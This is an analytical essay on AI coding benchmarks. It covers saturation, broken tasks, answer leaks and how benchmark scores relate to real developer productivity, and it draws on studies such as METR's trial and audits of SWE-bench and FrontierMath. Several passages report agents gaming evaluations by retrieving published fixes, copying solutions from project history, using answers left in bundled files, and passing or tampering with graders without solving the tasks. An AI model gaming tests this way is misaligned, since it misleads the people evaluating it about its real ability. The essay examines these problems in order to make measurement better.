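*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI coding tools that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

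The developers took 19% longer with AI than without it, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Surveys that ask people how much an agent helps them are therefore weak evidence of how well it works.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified, so the trial seems to reveal a huge gap between the score and real use. But it measured time, which depends on more than the agent's success rate. Suppose a developer needs time T to do a task alone, and spends time c instructing the agent, waiting for it and checking its work. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the developer starts again after a failure, the expected time is:

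c + (1 − p)T

If a developer needs time T to do a task alone, spends time c supervising an agent that succeeds with probability p, and does the task alone when the agent fails, then a 19% slowdown means that c = (0.19 + p)T. The agent might succeed 20% of the time and take 39% of T to supervise, or succeed 60% of the time and take 79%. The trial's main result fits either case, and neither requires the agent to have been tuned to benchmarks.

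Becker and colleagues considered 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' earlier experience with AI tools. Developers who know a project very well have less to gain from AI help, so the result may not apply to newcomers. It is also weak evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026.

### More code than people can review

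*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company with a "2x mandate" from management. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the number of pull requests also grew, about nine times as many went through without human review as before. Late in the period, the company also began letting software approve some changes automatically.

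AI-written pull requests were as likely to be merged as others, after the researchers adjusted for the author, the month and the size of the change. But after the mandate, AI-written requests drew about 9% more comments from human reviewers and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. Reviewers may have been asking for repairs that a merge rate doesn't record, so the similar merge rates alone may overstate how well the agents' work compared with people's. Merging also became easier if automatic approval was less strict than a person would have been.

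*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests to open-source projects from 224 organisations that publish AI software. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of the requests contained traces of AI use. Someone other than the request's author had reviewed about 80% of the requests without such traces. The review rate for requests with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

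That difference disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. The group called fleet operators in the study has the lowest review rates, below 30%. Their review rate was already unusually low, at about 50%, in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests, meaning those a person wrote with AI help, without an explicit review. About two thirds of these requests came from people who didn't own any of the code they were changing. Contributors with little or no ownership had their AI-assisted changes merged in less than a day on average, faster than core members did. This could mean that the changes were small and obviously correct, or that nobody looked closely.

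Acceptance rates from working projects are hard to compare with those from controlled studies, because people in real projects often choose which of an agent's changes to submit. METR's maintainers judged whatever the agent produced.

### Other reasons for disappointing results

If a benchmark score rises by 20 points and a company's output barely changes, the developer may have tuned the agent to the benchmark, or the company may be unable to use the extra code. Suppose a feature takes ten hours of work, four for writing code and six for planning, review and testing. An agent that halves the writing time lets the team produce 25% more. Even an agent that wrote perfect code instantly would let it produce only 67% more.

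Slow adoption can similarly make a good agent look weak when its effect is averaged over a whole firm. If an agent doubled output on 17% of a firm's work and nobody used it for the rest, total output would rise by only 17%.

People also give better agents harder work. In this invented example, the newer agent is better at both kinds of job, but its overall success rate is slightly lower:

| Agent | Success on easy jobs | Success on hard jobs | Share of jobs that are hard | Overall success |
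|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80% | 40% | 10% | 76% |
| Newer | 90% | 60% | 50% | 75% |

The company study is weak evidence that such changes happen. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests had a median of 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for others. But size is only a rough guide to difficulty, since agents may also write more code than a job needs.

Studies of real use take months to run and publish, so their results often describe older models than the benchmark scores they are compared with. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified in 2026, but the slowdown METR measured involved a different agent, more than a year older.

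These problems can hide the effects of benchmark tuning as well as produce results that look like them. A team may give an agent only the jobs that suit it and fix its mistakes before anyone counts the result. The agent's merge rate could then rise even if all its recent gains were specific to a benchmark. Deployment figures alone therefore don't prove that a benchmark score is sound or that it's inflated.

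### A study that could detect tuning

To find out whether benchmark scores rise faster than reliability in real use, researchers would have to test successive models on the same work and use the same standard for accepting the results. METR's maintainer study came close, but it used tasks from a benchmark. The Remote Labor Index keeps the same projects and rating scale, but the agents' tools and budgets have changed between rounds.

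A company could start with 400 unpublished jobs from its backlog, chosen because staff wanted them done and before any agent had tried them. Several generations of models would attempt every job a few times, so the company could also calculate pass^k. Reviewers would follow one written rule for accepting work, without knowing whether it came from a person or a model, or which model. They should assess old and new models' work in the same weeks, because growing stricter or more tired over a year could create a false trend. The same models would also attempt the popular benchmark, without access to its published answers.

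Comparing odds as well as percentage points would help. If the benchmark score rises from 60% to 80%, the odds of success are multiplied by about 2.7. If the older model completed 30% of the company's jobs acceptably, the same improvement in odds would mean the newer one completed about 53%. A result of 40% would suggest that the benchmark overstates progress.

This shortfall could still come from skills that the benchmark doesn't test, such as handling a vague request. The researchers could give the agents a second version of each job, with the missing details filled in, and grade the results with both hidden tests and reviewers. If the newer model gained as much on these versions as on the benchmark, vague requests would be the likely problem. If it gained much less even on fully specified jobs graded by tests, benchmark-specific tuning or contamination would be the better explanation.

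The study would have to be large. Suppose the older and newer models get different results on 30% of tasks, and the newer one gains 15 points overall. With 400 company jobs and 500 benchmark tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two gains would be about 7 points. The study could detect a 10-point shortfall but would probably miss a 5-point one. At half an hour per attempt, reviewers would need 400 hours to assess one attempt by each model at the 400 jobs.

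A company that can't set aside a fixed set of jobs could instead assign new jobs at random to the older or newer model, without telling reviewers which model did the work. Both models would then get a similar mix of easy and hard jobs, even if the mix changed from month to month. The company would have to repeat the comparison each time it changed models, while the older one was still available.

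## When to retire a benchmark and how to replace it

Comparing several generations of agents requires a benchmark that stays useful for years, and few agent benchmarks have. Four checks help to decide whether a benchmark's scores are still worth collecting:

1. Are the top scores within noise of the ceiling, which is the score of someone who does every task correctly?
2. How many tasks are broken, so that correct work fails or incomplete work passes?
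3. Have the answers leaked, either into training data or to places an agent can reach during the test?
4. Does the score still predict anything outside the test?

The remedy depends on which check the benchmark fails. Its maintainers can repair broken tasks and block access to published answers, but they can't remove an answer that a model has memorised. If the only problem is that the best agents all score near the maximum, the benchmark is still useful for comparing weaker agents, or the cost of running the best ones. A score that predicts nothing outside the test is useless, even if every task is sound.

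Broken tasks also lower the highest possible score. If 15% of a benchmark's tasks reject correct work, a top score of 80% leaves only 5 points of room for improvement, rather than 20. Faults in the grader matter more as scores rise, because they account for a larger share of the remaining failures. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark in which researchers had to edit 14.6% of the problems. They then compared two language models as judges of the answers, and the choice of judge changed the ranking of the models being tested. When people checked cases where the judges disagreed on sound problems, one judge, Omni-Judge, was wrong 96.4% of the time.

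### SWE-bench Verified

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran its model o3 on SWE-bench Verified 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person.

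In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the issue didn't mention. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues in a function that finds modular roots. The benchmark's task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly and still failed.

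The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to all 500, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed. Tests that reject correct work are more common in such a sample because they cause failures. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. For the overall rate to be 59.4%, another 215 of the 362 unaudited tasks, which o3 solved consistently, would also have to be faulty. OpenAI's sample was also less likely to include lenient tests, because they help agents pass.

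If a correct solver failed all 82 tasks, it could score at most 83.6%. The top score in February was 80.9%, with a standard error of 1.8 points on 500 tasks, so the best agents were already within sampling error of that ceiling. But Claude Opus 5 later scored 97%, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered the original fixes or guessed what the tests required, or the reviewers may have been too quick to call some tasks impossible.

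To check for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5 could see the human-written fix, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much, and staff read the examples that OpenAI published. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed and quoted a comment from the fix word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced another fix when given a short piece of the task's description.

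This shows that some answers had got into training data, but not how many points they added. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, which make up 6.2% of the benchmark, give a rough idea of the scale. However, the model may have solved some of them without having memorised the fixes, and it may also have memorised fixes for ordinary tasks.

The evidence on the fourth check is mixed. Among models released up to 2025, METR's maintainers generally approved more patches from those with higher scores. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, however, the score rose by about 8 points while results on CAISI's unpublished PortBench hardly changed. OpenAI wrote that gains on SWE-bench Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real-world ability, but its audit couldn't establish this because it didn't measure real-world work.

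SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good way to rank leading agents. But a team whose small model solves 40% of the tasks can still use the benchmark to check whether a change helped, provided the team has kept the answers out of the model's training data.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its ceiling

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and the Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to it. OpenAI had checked the new benchmark for leaks and found some, but they were rarer and milder than in the old one, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. It audited the tasks themselves only later. In July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then, the top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

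An automatic filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI had only these reviewed, in two ways. In the first, agents built on Codex went through each task several times, exploring the project and running its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before reading the filter's analysis. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a faulty task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two.

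Some of the broken tasks are broken only because their tests are too lenient. These tests let incomplete work pass, but correct work still passes too, so they don't lower the maximum achievable score.

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks marked as broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tests merely too lenient | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Tasks a correct solver should fail | 23.3% | 24.7% |
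| Resulting ceiling | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The engineers marked 49 more tasks as broken, but the two ceilings are close because most of the difference comes from lenient tests. The engineers' ceiling may be slightly too high, because a task could have several labels and some tasks they labelled mainly as lenient may also reject correct work.

A score above about 77% therefore needs an explanation. According to the first review, a correct solver should pass 561 tasks. An agent that scores 80.3% has passed 587, so it passed at least 26 tasks that it should have failed. That minimum assumes it solved every sound task. If it solved 90% of them, it also passed 82 of the 170 unfair tasks, almost half. To reach the 89.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5.5, an agent would have to pass at least 96 of the 170.

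Answer retrieval is one likely explanation. In Cursor's rerun, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, below the ceiling, when it couldn't reach published fixes. A model may also have memorised some fixes, particularly if its developer trained it on newer public code. An agent may also pass by guessing well, for instance by studying how a project names its functions and choosing the name the tests use. A newer model may be better at this than the reviewers assumed.

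OpenAI may also have overcounted. Its reviewers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they may have expected to find faults. "Not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks, which could reflect either an accurate filter or this expectation. Mixing in 100 unflagged tasks would have helped to measure the bias. It would also have shown how many faults the filter missed. Any missed faults would lower the ceiling further and make high scores harder to explain.

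A tester could run a leading agent on only the 170 unfair tasks, without access to the published fixes. If the agent still passed many of them, and models couldn't recall those fixes when questioned, overcounting or good guessing would be the better explanation.

Datacurve, a company that makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, got a similar result by another method. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, it took 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each attempt really solved the task. The benchmark's graders had rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. If these rates hold in general, an agent that truly solves a share p of the tasks should score:

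0.76p + 0.085(1 − p)

An agent that solves half the tasks would score 42%, and one that solves them all would score 76%, close to the ceiling from OpenAI's audit. That agreement may be partly luck. All attempts at a task face the same tests, so with only 30 tasks, the 24% error rate could easily be off by 15 points. Datacurve also reported error rates of only 1.1% and 0.3% for its own benchmark.

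### Who gains when a benchmark goes

OpenAI competes on the tests it audited, and it benefited when one ranking dropped SWE-Bench Pro. The testing firm Artificial Analysis originally included part of SWE-Bench Pro in its Coding Agent Index. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 points on that part, compared with 64 to 84 on the rest of the index's tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced that part with DeepSWE, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points overall and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

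However, Artificial Analysis made that change in mid-June, before OpenAI published its audit, because it had found models copying solutions from the projects' stored history.

Scale AI, which built SWE-Bench Pro, doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the July audit. One outside company, Faros AI, agreed with it. Its *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* says that the company's own language-model judge had already flagged the same kind of fault in a test of about 100 tasks. Faros AI promotes graded scoring as an alternative to pass-or-fail tests, so it isn't neutral either. A review by people with no product to sell would be stronger evidence, and anyone could do one because the 731 tasks are public.

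### Repairing a benchmark

Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath instead of retiring it. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked its problems, which typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. When Epoch AI published an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

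Even a benchmark carefully written by experts evidently needs an audit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI had people check them before it released new scores. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the result, published on 12 June, was that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

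Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose after the revision but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The old version therefore ranked models fairly well but understated how much mathematics they could do. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that one model went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, the hardest part. The corrections can't easily explain the whole increase. A model that solved 17 of the original 48 private problems would reach 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%, only if it had failed all seven removed problems and all 12 corrected ones, then solved all 12 after the corrections. The test settings may also have changed.

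Correcting Tier 4 made it more accurate but left less room for scores to rise. Digital Applied listed Claude Fable 5 at 88% in June. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The corrected version had distinguished the leading models for about three months.

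Repairing a grader can take much less work than writing new tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.1 kept all 66 tasks from version 4.0 and changed only the grading. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that the new graders accept valid solutions the old ones rejected. They also run the agent's code in a separate process with fewer permissions, so it can't tamper with the grading. Artificial Analysis applied the new graders to agents' saved work, so it didn't have to run the agents again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the grader for one problem had been at fault, and that regrading old answers in January 2026 gave five model configurations credit for the problem.

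### What CORE-Bench could still measure

When scores reach the ceiling, developers usually move to a harder test, as they did with each new version of ARC-AGI. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, argue that this throws away information. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, which gives an agent the code and data behind a scientific paper and requires it to reproduce a result from the paper.

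The researchers read agents' records and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In some of those 20, the answer was in a file that came with the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into these problems, so saturation made the benchmark easier to audit. The researchers corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, bringing the total to 39. The best agent then solved all 39, and the next four solved 38 each.

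They also assembled 19 tasks, mainly from physics, engineering and economics, which CORE-Bench Hard hadn't covered. Two agents solved all 19, so their skill apparently wasn't confined to the original subjects. But the new tasks have the same format, so the result doesn't rule out tuning to that format. The researchers had also removed several tasks after studying agents' failures. That was reasonable if the tasks were faulty, but it can only have raised the scores.

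Other measures still separated agents that accuracy couldn't:

- GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but the first cost about 60% less to run.
- GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the researchers' own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code.
- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.
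- Five agents succeeded in 93% of repeated runs but gave their own work an average confidence of 32.1%. None was better than chance at telling its successes from its failures.

Finally, the researchers measured whether an agent saved people time. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, using GPT-5.4 in Codex for half of the sessions. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. That probably understates the time saved, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit, while none of the sessions with it did. The agent needed no help after setup in 19 of its 25 sessions.

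METR's 2025 trial found a slowdown instead, but its developers were changing code they had known for years, whereas these researchers were getting strangers' code to run. The participants also co-wrote the study. The 20 papers had no verified answers, so the study measured speed but not correctness.

Nadgir and colleagues make a good case for keeping a saturated benchmark whose tasks are sound and whose answers haven't leaked. Their argument is weaker for SWE-bench Verified. An agent that remembers a fix can produce it cheaply every time, so a leak would distort measurements of cost and consistency as well as accuracy.

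### Choosing a replacement

Each kind of replacement solves some of these problems and has costs of its own.

| Design | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | A trusted organisation has to keep them and run every test | Outsiders can't check them for errors |
| Dated tasks | Someone has to add tasks and retest models regularly | Difficulty changes from one batch to the next |
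| Purpose-written tasks | Experts spend days on each task | Tasks can still contain errors, and scores can still saturate |
| Human grading | Experts have to review each new model's work | It is slow, and graders disagree |
| An index with a private share | Its operator has to keep replacing tests | Scores from different versions aren't comparable |

Private tasks protect against leaks only if developers can't see them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that these included 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the held-back problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI could see (11%) at least once. This doesn't suggest an unfair advantage, but eight solved problems are too few to rule one out.

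Tasks with known dates guard against memorised answers, but they can still become too easy. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped two such benchmarks that models had saturated: AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems from that year, and LiveCodeBench, which collects recent programming problems.

Tasks written specifically for a benchmark avoid the mismatch between an issue and tests that a programmer wrote for another reason. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects. DeepSWE's graders check how a program behaves, not how the agent wrote it. Such care takes a lot of time, and maintainers spent over 6,000 hours in total on FrontierCode's first 150 tasks.

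Much of the work of human grading has to be repeated for every model. If three evaluators each spend 20 minutes on each of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects, grading one model takes 240 hours of evaluator time. Grading mathematical proofs requires rarer expertise. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a group of experts who met at Harvard for two days to grade AI proofs. They accepted proofs with small, easily repaired flaws, but some answers were so close to the borderline that the final scores were partly a matter of chance.

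A program can do this grading if the proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces 68 open problems graded this way. No solution could have leaked when the set appeared, because nobody had one. The method depends on translating each problem into Lean correctly. AI wrote 18 of the 68 translations, and Epoch AI warns that there may be mistakes. Most of the work that agents do can't be checked this way.

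Automatic graders also have to be secure. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports the team's finding that an agent could pass the graders on several well-known benchmarks without solving the tasks.

An index combines several tests, so one can be retired without ending the series. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its Intelligence Index in September because models had saturated it. It also gave more weight to private tests to prevent gaming. By November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index combined nine tests. One uses 657 unpublished tasks from AutomationBench, the test of office work on which Anthropic and Meta had reported very different scores.

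The company that writes a private test can still see it. FrontierCode makes up 15% of the index's total weight, and its maker, Cognition, also sells a coding agent. The weights are also a matter of judgment. A buyer who needs an agent only for office work would do better to look at the office-work part of the index than at the total.

Frequent changes also make it hard to follow progress. Artificial Analysis published eight versions of its Coding Agent Index between May and November 2026. The index used SWE-Bench Pro for about a month and DeepSWE for about four months. GPT-5.5's score rose 11 points in June only because the tests changed. To keep scores comparable across versions, an operator can run the same agents on the old and new versions and publish both sets of scores, as Epoch AI began to do when it retested older models on the corrected FrontierMath.

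The operator could also announce its retirement rule before seeing the next round of scores. For example, it might drop a test once the three best agents score within two standard errors of a ceiling that independent reviewers estimated. No developer could then get a test removed just because a competitor was winning on it.
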